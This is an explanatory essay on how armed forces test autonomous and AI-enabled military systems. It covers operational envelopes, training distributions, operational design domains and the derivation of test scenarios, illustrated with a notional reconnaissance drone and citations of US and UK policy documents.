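# Testing military autonomous systems for future engagements: scenarios, operational envelopes and unseen situations

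## Operational testing and why learned autonomy makes it harder

A military autonomous system is a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or weapon that does some of its work without continuous human control. Before an armed force fields such a system, testers try to find out how it will behave in service. They cannot reproduce future battles on a test range, so they choose scenarios that resemble the intended use, run the system through them and state the conditions under which their findings hold. These conditions are the system's operational envelope. Most of this method predates autonomy and was developed for crewed aircraft, ships and missiles. Most of the public documents that describe it are American.

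### Developmental and operational test

A developmental test checks whether a system meets its design requirements, for example whether a radar reaches the range in the contract or an autopilot holds altitude within the agreed tolerance. The manufacturer does much of this testing and government engineers do the rest. In the US Air Force, those engineers belong mainly to the Air Force Test Center, which has test wings at Eglin and Edwards air bases, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF [Department of the Air Force] AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). In an operational test, typical users try to accomplish a mission with the system under realistic conditions.

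A drone can pass an engineer's trial and still fail an operational test. Its camera may resolve a truck at the specified distance, but a tired crew working at night may be unable to mark out a search area before the truck leaves.

In the United States, operational testing is carried out by agencies within the armed services that are separate from the offices buying the equipment. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a Department of Defense instruction covering all types of weapons, requires these agencies to test the version that units will receive, or one representative of it, with trained operators. They must test it in operationally relevant extremes of weather and terrain and against the threats expected during the programme's life. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office the Pentagon cut back sharply in 2025, monitors the tests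 of selected programmes and reports on them independently.

Testers judge whether a system is effective and whether it is suitable. It is effective if representative users can accomplish the mission with it in the planned environment, which includes the enemy. It is suitable if it is reliable, safe, easy enough to maintain and transport, and compatible with the unit's other equipment. A drone that finds nine targets in ten but needs a new motor after every second flight is effective but unsuitable. Testers also judge survivability and lethality where they apply.

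### Autonomy and machine learning

Autonomy concerns what a system does without a person once it is running, whereas machine learning is a way of making software. People often use the terms interchangeably. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns against this, and covers autonomous systems that run on complicated hand-written rules as well as those that learned from data. An official quoted in the department's news release *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) likewise expected some autonomous weapons to contain no AI.

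The Israeli Harpy drone is an old example of autonomy without machine learning. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect enemy radar emitters and attack them without an operator choosing each one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, used machine learning without this kind of autonomy. Its software picked out objects in drone video for human analysts but did not steer or attack anything. Some weapons now seem to combine machine learning with autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence describes the Russian V2U, a drone that loiters until it finds a target, as able to work without a radio link, and it can reportedly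 use AI to perceive, select and attack targets.

A weapon's autonomy also depends on the orders governing its use. Anduril, an American manufacturer, describes its Altius drones as able to recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each engagement. A test with that operator in place covers only that way of using the drone. If commanders later drop the approval step, they will be using the drone in a way nobody has tested, even though its software is unchanged.

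### How a learned component gets its behaviour

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Suppose a drone needs a recogniser that finds armoured vehicles in pictures of the ground. Engineers collect tens of thousands of pictures, and people mark the vehicles in each. The recogniser starts as a large set of adjustable numbers with arbitrary values. A training program feeds it a picture, compares its output with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result may work very well, but no line of its code defines a tank. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood on bare earth, the recogniser may have learned to respond partly to bare earth, and an engineer will not find this by reading the code.

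Performance therefore depends on the training distribution, which is the range of situations in the data or simulations from which the system learned, and how often each occurs. An example with invented figures shows why frequency matters. Suppose 2 per cent of the training pictures contain snow, and the recogniser errs on 2 per cent of snowless pictures and half of snowy ones. On new pictures in the same proportions, its error rate is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.50, or about 3 per cent, which looks excellent. In a winter campaign where nine pictures in ten show snow, the same recogniser's error rate is 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.50, or about 45 per cent.

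This is a good reason for the strict data requirements in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the American manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Developers train the model on one dataset and tune it on a second, the validation set, drawn from the same population. They share a third, the test set, with the testers, but this may also come from that population, in which case it would yield the flattering 3 per cent. The manual therefore adds an independent test set, which shares no items with the others and which the developers never receive. It must contain some examples that resemble the training data and some that are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from the training distribution in a way that may affect performance. These examples help test for a condition such as snow if somebody thought to include it, but they help less with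 conditions nobody anticipated.

Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. The manual tells testers to plan for this. Compressing a model to fit a drone's small computer may change it again. A test result therefore applies to the specific model and hardware tested.

Testers can use pictures to test the recogniser by itself, but the drone also has an airframe, a radio link and a crew. Test flights of the whole system against a realistic enemy are slow and expensive, and no two are quite alike. Testers therefore use live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real equipment (live), people in simulators (virtual) and fully simulated forces (constructive). A real drone might fly over an empty range while its computer receives images of a simulated tank company, and an officer in a simulator elsewhere might command the troops it supports.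 The Department of Defense recommends the technique in its manual, partly because testers can replicate a given scenario and partly because it helps them move from testing the model to testing the whole system.

### The interpolation problem

No programme can try every condition, so testers of any complicated machine must infer how it will behave between the conditions they tried. Aircraft testers can use physics to do this. An aircraft's stall speed, below which the wing no longer holds it up, grows with the square root of its weight. If it stalls at 100 knots when it weighs 10 tonnes, it should stall at 120 knots at 14.4 tonnes, and a flight at that weight will check the prediction. Once both speeds are confirmed, the testers can calculate a stall speed of 110 knots at 12.1 tonnes without flying at that weight. They also know from physics where to expect abrupt changes, such as near the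 speed of sound, so they advance in small steps there.

Behind this lies an assumption about how fast performance can change. Write p(x) for the probability that a system succeeds in condition x, and suppose testers know a number L such that

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

for any two conditions x and y. Each test point then vouches for its neighbourhood. If a drone finds its target 95 per cent of the time at 4 kilometres' visibility, if the requirement is 80 per cent, and if success cannot change by more than 10 percentage points per kilometre, then the requirement holds for 1.5 kilometres on either side, from 2.5 to 5.5. For an aircraft, theory and long experience supply something close to L. For most learned components nobody has it. The same drone may do well at 4 kilometres and at 2 and badly at 3, because haze of just that thickness blurs an edge on which its recogniser had come to depend.

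The Pentagon's developmental-test office describes the difficulty in much these terms on an undated page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible, the office writes, only when someone can describe the performance envelope, so that testers can interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond the tested region (the part of the envelope for which they have evidence). It finds no underlying theory of machine learning that would allow this. It also writes that such systems often show chaotic changes in response to small variations in input, and here I would put the emphasis elsewhere

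Most small changes to a picture do not change a good recogniser's answer, and for some small networks mathematicians can prove that no change below a given size will. Those proofs cover changes to pixels, but testers want to know about the effects of fog, dust and decoys, and no general formula converts a guarantee about pixels into one about those conditions.

The crew of an ordinary aircraft covers many such gaps. When a sensor gives an odd reading, the pilot looks out of the window, so the test results partly reflect the pilot's judgment. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes the lack of continuous control by a human operator as a key challenge in testing autonomous systems. The machine has to observe, orient itself, decide and act across a wide range of conditions, and responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, the developer and the tester. How much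 human backup is lost varies, since a supervisor can still handle some surprises if the link holds and there is time to react.

The National Academies committee called it a certainty that fielded models will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It is hard to dispute that a system in long use against an enemy who wants to surprise it will encounter such conditions. Unanticipated behavior is less certain in any single case, since a model may handle a new condition well, but testers have no dependable way to tell beforehand which conditions it will handle.

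The committee also concluded that the Air Force's established sequence of developmental testing, operational testing and then fielding does not work for AI. The sequence suited weapons that did not change after they were built, but AI needs retraining as conditions change. The committee wanted aircraft to record data in service and send it back for retraining and retesting, though it acknowledged that forward units often lack the bandwidth to send it. In 2023 it found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for any of this.

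### The rules in force

Directive 3000.09 is the oldest of the American rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It applies to weapons, with or without AI, so it doesn't cover an unarmed scouting robot. It requires rigorous verification of hardware and software and realistic developmental and operational testing, to establish that the weapon functions as anticipated in realistic environments against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This requirement is hard to meet for a learned component, because its training data is likely to lack a clever countermeasure.

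On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the Pentagon now uses "Department of War" as a secondary name) 90 days to issue an update, with annual reviews to follow. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have been made public by early October. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary with concerns about a rapid revision and asked what would mitigate the risks if it compressed testing. The memorandum does not order compressed testing. It calls for testing, evaluation, validation and verification of the AI that national security agencies adopt. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside intended operating conditions, which most testers could not vouch for. But it also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and the officials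 who write the update will have some say in whether a long test is considered an unnecessary barrier.

Manual 5000.101, in effect since 9 December 2024, supplies the procedures for operational testing. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software trains on labelled examples, as the recogniser above did, because the Department of Defense considers that the most mature area for test procedures. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The Department has promised to update the manual once procedures for these mature. Until then, the general instruction on operational testing still applies to a drone that learned air combat by fighting thousands of simulated duels, but the manual's special procedures do not.

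The September 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing and states that it is not a directive. It applies to military systems that act physically and independently, and excludes decision aids such as Maven's and simple automatic devices. The developmental-test office refers readers to such guidance on its undated page because formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI is not yet available.

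Britain's nearest equivalent to Directive 3000.09 is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published the first part in November 2024, and staff across the ministry and the armed forces must follow its directions. JSP 936 covers all uses of AI in defence, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons, whether or not AI is involved. JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of these, reliability, requires those responsible for an AI-enabled system to demonstrate that it is reliable, robust and secure.

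## What an operational envelope is

An operational envelope is the set of conditions, declared in advance, in which designers intend a system to work and testers assess it. These conditions cover the environment, the mission, the threat, the system's own side and the state of the system itself. They matter because a claim that a system is reliable means little unless it specifies where, when and against whom. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing includes a similar requirement in its definition of reliable AI, which must have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them.

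The American documents do not use a single term for the operational envelope. The manual requires testers to define the "operational space" and explain the system's performance throughout it. Elsewhere it refers to an "operating envelope" and a "performance envelope", and its glossary defines none of the three. In the Department of Defense's developmental-test guidebook, "performance envelope" means the conditions and combinations of conditions in which the system is expected to perform. An aircraft engineer would probably take the term to mean how high, how fast and how heavily loaded an aircraft can fly.

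### Writing an envelope down

One hypothetical example is a small, unarmed aircraft that finds military vehicles and reports their positions by radio. It carries a daylight camera and a thermal camera, and searches an area that its operator marks on a map. A learned component recognises the vehicles. The aircraft's designers choose eight factors, which are conditions that testers can vary, and give each one four levels. All the values are invented.

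| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | How an exit would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility (environment) | over 10 km | 5–10 km | 2–5 km | 1–2 km | Low contrast in the picture; weather reports |
| Light (environment) | daylight | twilight | moonlit night | dark night | No exit possible: the levels cover every case |
| Ground (environment) | bare earth | grass or crops | woodland | town | Map, or an operator watching the video |
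| Vehicle movement (mission) | parked | on a road, up to 40 km/h | on a road, 40–80 km/h | cross-country, up to 40 km/h | Measured speed |
| Concealment (threat) | none | trees | camouflage nets | nets, plus decoys of known types | Usually no sign |
| Satellite navigation (threat) | working | lost for up to 2 min | lost for 2–5 min | lost for 5–10 min | Receiver alarm and clock; perhaps nothing if the signals are false |
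| Radio link (own forces) | unbroken | gaps of up to 1 min | gaps of 1–10 min | gaps of 10–30 min | Clock |
| Cameras (system state) | both clean | both working, lenses dirty | daylight camera only | thermal camera only | Self-test, which may miss dirt |

The limits should follow from the mission. Without satellite signals, the aircraft estimates its position from its own motion, and the estimate drifts. If it drifts by 10 metres a minute and users of its reports need positions accurate to within 100 metres, the designers can accept a signal loss of at most ten minutes. If users needed accuracy to within 50 metres, the same aircraft would have a narrower envelope, with a limit of five minutes.

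The table includes only eight factors. The guidebook lists ten for weather alone, including humidity, sun angle and wind, and also covers terrain, background clutter, the enemy and friendly units. Even this small table yields 65,536 combinations, and the guidebook estimates that the possible combinations across all factors could easily run to billions or trillions. Whoever drafts an envelope has to leave most conditions out of the table and deal with them some other way, usually by stating a fixed assumption such as "wind below 12 metres a second".

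Some combinations also have to go. No vehicle can hide under trees on bare earth, so the designers can strike that pair out and lose nothing. They also strike out the daylight camera alone on a dark night, because the aircraft would see almost nothing, and radio gaps of 10 to 30 minutes when the vehicles are moving, because the report would arrive too late to be of use. These combinations can all occur in a war. Excluding them from the envelope does not prevent them, and somebody still has to decide what the crew and the aircraft should do when they come up. In symbols, if F₁ to F₈ are the sets of levels and X is the set of excluded combinations, the envelope is

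E = (F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈) \ X

that is, every way of picking one level from each factor, less the exclusions.

The same document should state the assumptions about the enemy and about the aircraft's own side. The designers might assume that the enemy uses only the twelve vehicle types in the intelligence library and has no weapon that reaches the aircraft's height. They might also assume that one trained operator controls one aircraft and that the maps are less than a year old. Testers hold these assumptions constant while they vary the factors, so if the enemy fields a thirteenth vehicle type, the crew will have no test results from which to judge what to expect.

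The last column is the one drafters are most likely to leave blank. A receiver can raise an alarm when it loses satellites, and a clock can time the gap, but a new kind of decoy gives no warning because it works only if the aircraft fails to detect it. The American manual tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) adds that developers need methods to distinguish a system that has left its envelope from one that is working from a wrong model of that envelope. For example, the aircraft might judge visibility from the contrast of distant hills. When mist lies in the valley under clear air, it will estimate 10 kilometres and keep searching, though it can see none of the vehicles below. A rule to turn back when visibility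 drops below 1 kilometre would not help, because the aircraft measures visibility in the wrong way.

### What people confuse it with

The physical performance envelope is the range of heights, speeds, weights and loads that the machine can handle. The American *Performance Specification Guide SD-15* deals with such an envelope when it calls for demonstrations of a tanker's flying qualities throughout its ranges of altitude, airspeed and gross weight. The notional aircraft flies well over a snowfield, so it is inside its physical envelope there, but it is outside its operational envelope because snow is not among the four kinds of ground in the table. If the designers declare that the aircraft will operate from a high airstrip on hot afternoons, when the air there is too thin to lift it, they have made a drafting mistake by including in the operational envelope a condition in which the aircraft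 cannot fly.

The envelope and the training distribution normally each include conditions that the other lacks. The table includes dirty lenses, but the training pictures may all have come from clean ones. The training set may also hold thousands of pictures of trucks in snow, because they were easy to get, even though the aircraft isn't meant to work there. An envelope also marks only whether conditions are in or out, not how often they occur. Dark nights over towns could be in both and still make up one training picture in ten thousand. The American manual keeps the two separate by suggesting one measure of test adequacy that compares the test data with the training data, and another that compares the test data with the operational environment.

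The tested region is the part of the envelope where test evidence exists. If no test flight has taken place on a moonlit night over woodland, that combination is inside the envelope but outside the tested region. Testers also gather evidence beyond the envelope. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* calls for American test strategies to stress a system to at least the limits of its mission profile and, for some systems, past its normal operating limits, to check that the design is robust. A good result beyond the envelope may persuade the programme to redraw it, but until then users have no promise that the system will work in those conditions.

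A crewed aircraft shows how permission depends on evidence. After the US Navy Reserve's KC-130T tankers received a new propeller system, the Navy at first cleared only a single aircraft to refuel from them. Test crews then carried out envelope expansion testing, which ended in early 2025, and the Navy cleared a much wider range of its carrier aircraft, according to Naval Aviation News' *Navy’s Carrier Airwing Flies Further with Hercules’ New Tanker Approval* (2025). Somebody plainly wanted to use the tankers to refuel the carrier air wing before the tests, but the crews had no clearance to do so because they lacked the evidence.

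That clearance is an example of employment limits, the restrictions on where, when and for what people may use a fielded system. A commander may forbid flights over a town for political reasons even though the notional aircraft works well there. The commander may also ban flights above 3,000 metres but set no restriction on snow, so a flight over snow is permitted even though it is outside the envelope. Ordinary weapons are also used outside their envelopes, sometimes successfully. The guidebook notes that the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was built to destroy static targets such as buildings, and that crews later worked out techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. It warns that an autonomous system has no crew in continuous control to work out such techniques, so testers will probably have to show that a new use is sound.

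### The operational design domain

Civil road transport has the best-developed version of the idea. The industry standard SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) of a driving automation feature as the set of conditions under which it is "specifically designed to function". These include environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A driverless taxi's ODD might be one city's mapped streets in dry weather. A vehicle at Level 5, the standard's highest level of automation, needs no ODD because it can drive in every road condition that a human driver could manage.

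An ODD is specific to one system. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) criticizes standards committees for using the term "ODD taxonomy" when they are classifying features of the operational domain, the wider world in which all vehicles drive. The ODD changes whenever the system's sensors or design change. This distinction matters to testers because two reconnaissance aircraft over the same valley face the same weather and the same enemy but can have quite different envelopes. Fitting a better thermal camera to the notional aircraft gives it a new envelope that somebody must define and test.

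Lists of conditions, however long, always leave something out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) describes how ASAM OpenODD, a format from a German-based standards association, deals with this. A restrictive definition puts anything the author did not list outside the ODD, and a permissive one puts it inside. The author can choose between them for the whole document or for a single attribute. The table above doesn't mention snow, so a restrictive definition would exclude flight over a snowfield, while a permissive one would amount to a claim that the aircraft works there. For a learned component the restrictive definition seems much safer, since nobody has a theory for predicting performance over snow from results over crops. However, it would also exclude a field of sunflowers if the list said only "wheat", and a commander who finds everything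 excluded will soon stop consulting the document.

A list is also a poor way to describe how things relate to one another. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can enumerate every driving situation and asks instead that tests cover the essential ones. It argues that a complex ODD needs more than a hierarchy of categories and subcategories, because the description has to capture these relationships. Trees on bare earth are a trivial example, and a civilian lorry parked between two tanks would be a harder one for the notional aircraft.

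The ODD describes the road and the weather but leaves out the people who run the system, which is an obvious gap for a military reader. Shipping has a concept that fits better. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Rødseth and colleagues proposed an "operational envelope" for ships that starts from the ODD and adds the capabilities of the human operators and the fallbacks. If a ship can cross a busy strait only while a trained officer on shore is watching, its envelope includes that officer.

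Parry, Costello and colleagues brought the ODD to naval aviation by adapting the version used by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to an uncrewed aircraft that uses computer vision while refuelling in flight from a tanker. They began with the question that airworthiness officials need answered and split it into smaller questions until each matched something testers could measure, a technique known as dendritic analysis. The adapted ODD then set out the conditions for the task. They demonstrated the framework on data from the US Naval Academy with a model that the company Roboflow had trained. They claim that the framework offers a repeatable way to plan test events, which is more modest than a measured chance of safe refuelling. Their work does show that the ODD can be adapted from roads to a military task.

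Refuelling is a favourable case, however. The tanker's crew is on the same side and wants the contact to succeed, and the two aircraft can usually choose where and when to meet. If the cloud is too thick, they can try again higher up. A system searching for vehicles whose crews are trying to hide has none of these advantages.

### An enemy at the boundary

An automated car can decline to drive. When a Level 3 system in the SAE scheme cannot continue, it may rely on a person who is ready to take over. A Level 4 or 5 system must be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping at the roadside, which delays its passengers. ASAM OpenODD makes operators responsible for using the vehicle only inside its operational design domain (ODD). These arrangements assume that someone on the vehicle's side has some control over whether it is inside its ODD. Fog may defeat the car's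 cameras, but where fog forms does not depend on the cameras' weaknesses.

An enemy who learns that the notional aircraft cannot see through smoke has good reason to light fires. If the aircraft flies on, its reports become unreliable, and if it turns back, the enemy's column goes unobserved. Designers must decide how the aircraft should respond, but no response will complete the reconnaissance. The boundary of a military envelope is therefore useful to an enemy in a way that the boundary of a taxi's ODD is not, and a careful programme will keep parts of the envelope's boundary secret.

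This objection applies less to terrain than to some other parts of the envelope. An enemy can mine or flood a field but can do little to change the soil of a whole province. AMSP-06, a NATO standard for modelling the mobility of ground vehicles, combines soil strength, slope, vegetation and weather with a simulation of the vehicle to estimate the probability that it can cross a given piece of ground. Felske and colleagues read this as a rather sophisticated implicit ODD, because it gives planners a probability instead of a yes or no and lets them mark each item of terrain data as measured, inferred or notional.

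An envelope can also include enemy action. The notional aircraft's table allows for ten minutes of lost satellite navigation, so five minutes of jamming would not take it outside its envelope. Forcing a system out also takes resources or exposes the enemy. A jammer that runs for an hour gives away its position, and covering a whole district in smoke takes a lot of fuel. An envelope with thousands of combinations of conditions may be of little use if an enemy can force the system out by hiding a truck's outline with a bucket of mud, while a much smaller one may serve well if every exit requires the enemy to sacrifice a scarce jammer. Designers should therefore ask how easily an enemy could push the system across each boundary, which taxi companies seldom have to consider.

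*SecODD* (2026) adapts the ODD to software agents that defend computer networks, where an adversary is always present. Its envelope, like the one above, is mathematically a set of permitted combinations, but its factors are asset classes, time windows, levels of data sensitivity and permitted responses such as raising an alert or isolating a machine. The defender chooses all four, so an attacker cannot move the boundary by changing conditions on the network. An additional rule accounts for the attacker by allowing exceptions in context. For example, strong signs of ransomware, together with a fresh check that the system is intact, may temporarily let the agent isolate a production machine it would otherwise have to leave alone.

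The approach partly suits the aircraft. Its designers could restrict it to a marked area, a time window and a short list of actions such as searching, reporting and returning, and those limits would still apply in smoke. But they would only control what the aircraft may do, and smoke could still prevent it from recognising a tank. The exception rule also creates a weakness, because an attacker who can fake the signs of an emergency can widen the envelope.

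American rules partly address this. Under the manual, operational test plans must consider what might cause a system to operate outside its expected parameters and quantified bounds in a realistic environment, such as malicious tampering with data, and testers must identify and prioritise test cases accordingly. The ODD is therefore still a usable way to write down conditions in war, but the user cannot count on being able to stay inside it.

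### The aircraft that needs GPS

The guidebook includes an example that can be used to test the definition. Engineers design an autonomous aircraft that navigates by GPS for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict. Later, commanders need it in a high-intensity conflict where the enemy denies GPS. Is the aircraft outside its operational envelope?

GPS jamming does not change the aircraft's physical envelope, because the wings produce the same lift without satellites. It may not affect the recogniser either, since a truck looks the same from above whether or not GPS is working, and the images may therefore fall within the training distribution. The employment limits may also permit the flight if their author did not consider jamming. A check against any one of these three could clear the aircraft for a mission in which it may be unable to determine its position.

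The operational envelope correctly places the aircraft outside its limits when GPS is denied only if the document lists GPS as an assumption. If the document specifies only "surveillance in low-intensity conflict", the answer depends on what the reader thinks such a conflict involves, and many minor conflicts have involved jammers. A restrictive reading would put GPS denial outside the envelope because nobody listed it, and a permissive reading would put it inside. The guidebook warns that a poorly defined operational envelope leads developers and users to expect different things from the system. Its companion example is clearer. A ground vehicle built for fully marked American roads and then sent to Britain, where traffic drives on the other side, is obviously outside the conditions it was designed for.

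"GPS-denied" is also too coarse. With the drift assumed earlier, an aircraft that loses GPS for six minutes will misplace a vehicle by 60 metres, and one that loses it for an hour will misplace it by 600. Users who need accuracy within 100 metres can tolerate the six-minute loss but not the hour-long one. False signals are worse than either, because the receiver may raise no alarm and the aircraft may report a position in the wrong valley with high confidence. A useful envelope has to give durations and treat jamming and false signals as separate conditions.

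Commanders who need the aircraft anyway might ask the programme office to add GPS denial to the envelope. This would take an afternoon and bring the new conflict within the declared conditions, but the conflict would still be outside the tested region, and nobody would know any more about the aircraft. The lasting remedy is a different design. Inside GNSS's *Real-Time Automated Aerial Refueling with Stereo Vision* describes a refuelling system meant for use in or near combat areas, whose designers wanted it to be completely independent of satellite navigation. It relies on a pair of cameras, so its envelope does not need to specify satellite reception but presumably has to specify limits on glare, cloud and darkness.

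### Software that advises commanders

Operational envelopes are much harder to write for agentic AI in command and control than for an aircraft, where they can at least refer to a camera and the ground below it. Agentic AI here means software that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and a memory, to help commanders plan and direct their forces. The United States launched one such project, Agent Network, in June 2026. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agentic systems weaken. One assumption is that testers can define the limits of a system's possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent all of it.

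They illustrate this with a system that proposes to move two units. One is a maintenance unit, which would go from one support area to another. The other is screening the main attack, and the system would pull it away an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and try only one, which might well be the harmless one. The tester also couldn't list every reassignment in advance, because the system puts new ones together as it works.

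One proposal is a bounded mission envelope, modelled on the operational design domain (ODD). Testers would no longer try to show that the agent is sound in general. They would claim only that commanders can trust it in a specific role and context, for instance as an adviser, planner or coordinator, under stated assumptions. Since nobody can list all the possible behaviours, testers would declare an operational space, sample it in a structured way and measure how much of it they had covered.

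Richard and colleagues see two limits to borrowing the ODD from driving. Engineers can specify a driving ODD fairly well in advance by weather, road class and speed, but commanders operate in a contested space that is hard to specify this way. Command and control also faces an adversary to a degree that driving does not. The two limits are connected, because much of the difficulty in specifying the space comes from the enemy's freedom to change it. Richard and colleagues suggest that future work adapt methods from regulated civil industries that derive test scenarios, including adversarial ones, from a declared envelope.

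Their own cases also show that the part of the envelope covering the system's state can be hard to write. For the notional aircraft, that part is one row about cameras. But an agent's state includes everything it has stored and inferred since it was switched on, and its tools can change when an allied country connects its own system. Fixing the list of tools and wiping the memory at every change of watch would make the envelope possible to write, but it would also prevent the system in one of their scenarios from doing its job, which is to carry the picture of the situation from one watch to the next.

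## From a mission to a test scenario

Testers need a scenario, which describes a course of events with a setting, actors and a task, because an envelope only lists conditions and cannot itself be run. To write one, they start from the mission and work down to a single run with every value fixed. In the United States, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general instruction on operational testing, gives the job of writing scenarios to the programme manager and a working group of testers, users and others. They must derive the scenarios from existing documents, such as the concept of operations and the services' lists of mission-essential tasks, which makes it harder to invent a scenario that happens to suit the system.

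### From the mission to the conditions

The notional reconnaissance aircraft, again with invented figures, illustrates how to derive a test scenario from a mission. Its mission here is to report to a battalion commander whether enemy tanks are gathering in a valley before dawn.

The concept of operations describes how people intend to use the system on such missions. One soldier launches the aircraft 12 kilometres from the valley, marks a search area on the map, checks the aircraft's reports and forwards them to the battalion staff. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* includes an outline for a concept of operations, with separate headings for scenarios in nominal and off-nominal conditions. Military drafters could usefully copy this, since a concept that covers only normal conditions leaves testers to guess how people will use the system when something goes wrong. The Department of Defense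 complains in its guidebook on autonomous systems that concepts of operations are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete or untestable.

A mission profile adds numbers to the description of a mission. According to the Department of Defense's manual on test plans, *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), the American version, called the Operational Mode Summary and Mission Profile, describes every way of using the system and how often each will occur over the system's life. It also totals the operating and alert time for each kind of wartime mission. The profile for the aircraft might have 60 of every 100 wartime flights searching an area, 30 watching a road and 10 checking a spot somebody else has reported, with limits of 90 minutes a flight and four flights a day.

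Testers then break an area search into tasks: fly to the area, cover it, recognise vehicles, work out their positions, report and return. With a crewed aircraft they could almost stop there, because they can take a good deal of a pilot's judgment for granted. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) uses walking as an analogy. We can be confident that an adult who walks on asphalt can also walk on sand and snow, because people have a general method of walking, but we can't assume this of a machine. For an autonomous system, testers therefore also list the decisions within each task, such as which part of the area to search first, whether a warm shape is a vehicle, whether to report it at once or look again from another side, and when to return.

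For each decision, testers ask which conditions could change it. A camouflage net makes a shape harder to identify, which is a reason to take a second look. But an aircraft that lost satellite navigation seven minutes ago has already drifted by 70 metres. If a second look takes four minutes and the signal does not return, the drift will reach 110 metres and the report will be too inaccurate to use. Nets and jamming therefore belong in the same run. Testers might miss this if they considered one factor at a time. Under the policy quoted in *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a Defense Acquisition University page on rapid American programmes, users select the operational conditions in coordination with the independent test agency.

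The mission also determines the measures of success. The recogniser may find every tank, but the mission fails if the report arrives after the attack. Testers therefore measure how many tanks the battalion learned about, how soon and how accurately, as well as how many pictures the recogniser got right.

Only then do they plan individual runs. The manual on test plans requires the description of each test event to cover its purpose, the operators present, the environmental conditions, where threats are placed, and the number of runs or a way of deciding it. The description must also cover the factors and levels, which the manual gives as examples of "response variables", although statisticians use that term for outcomes, such as the error in a reported position.

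### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Engineers who test automated cars write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value.

In a functional scenario, the aircraft might search moonlit farmland where a few tanks stand under camouflage nets. As it approaches them, the enemy jams satellite navigation and the radio link drops out. Farm traffic uses a lane nearby, and some friendly trucks stand in a corner of the area. A tank officer without software expertise can read this description and point out unrealistic details, such as vehicles parked where nobody would park them.

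| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 2–5 km | 3 km |
| Moon | half to full | three-quarters full |
| Wind | 0–11 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Ground | grass or crops | pasture |
| Number of tanks | 2–4, parked | 3, parked along a hedge |
| Time since engines stopped | 1–6 hours | 3 hours |
| Concealment | nets | one net over each tank |
| Length of satellite jamming | 5–10 min | 8 min |
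| Distance to nearest tank when jamming starts | 1–3 km | 2 km |
| Length of radio gap | 1–10 min | 5 min |
| Delay from start of jamming to radio gap | 0–3 min | 1 min |
| Civilian vehicles | 0–6 | 2 tractors and 1 lorry |
| Friendly trucks | 0–4 | 2 |

The logical scenario has eleven ranges. Taking just three values from each would yield 3¹¹, or 177,147, concrete scenarios, so testers also need a way to choose among them, by hand or with automated search.

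The jamming starts when the aircraft reaches a set distance from the tanks. A fixed start time would work for a human pilot following a script, but this aircraft chooses its own route. If the testers switched the jammer on at 22:45, the aircraft might already have passed the tanks or might still be at the far end of the valley.

A few more details complete the run. The aircraft carries the software and cameras that units will receive, and both lenses are clean. It takes off at 22:10 to search a rectangle of 4 by 3 kilometres. The operator is a soldier who has taken the standard course and is on the third flight of the night. Surveyors have measured where each tank stands. The testers write the pass criteria beforehand, and the run passes only if it meets all of them:

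- Within 10 minutes of the start of jamming, the battalion staff have reports of at least two of the three tanks.
- Every reported position is within 100 metres of the surveyed one.
- The operator does not forward any tractor, lorry or friendly truck as an enemy vehicle.
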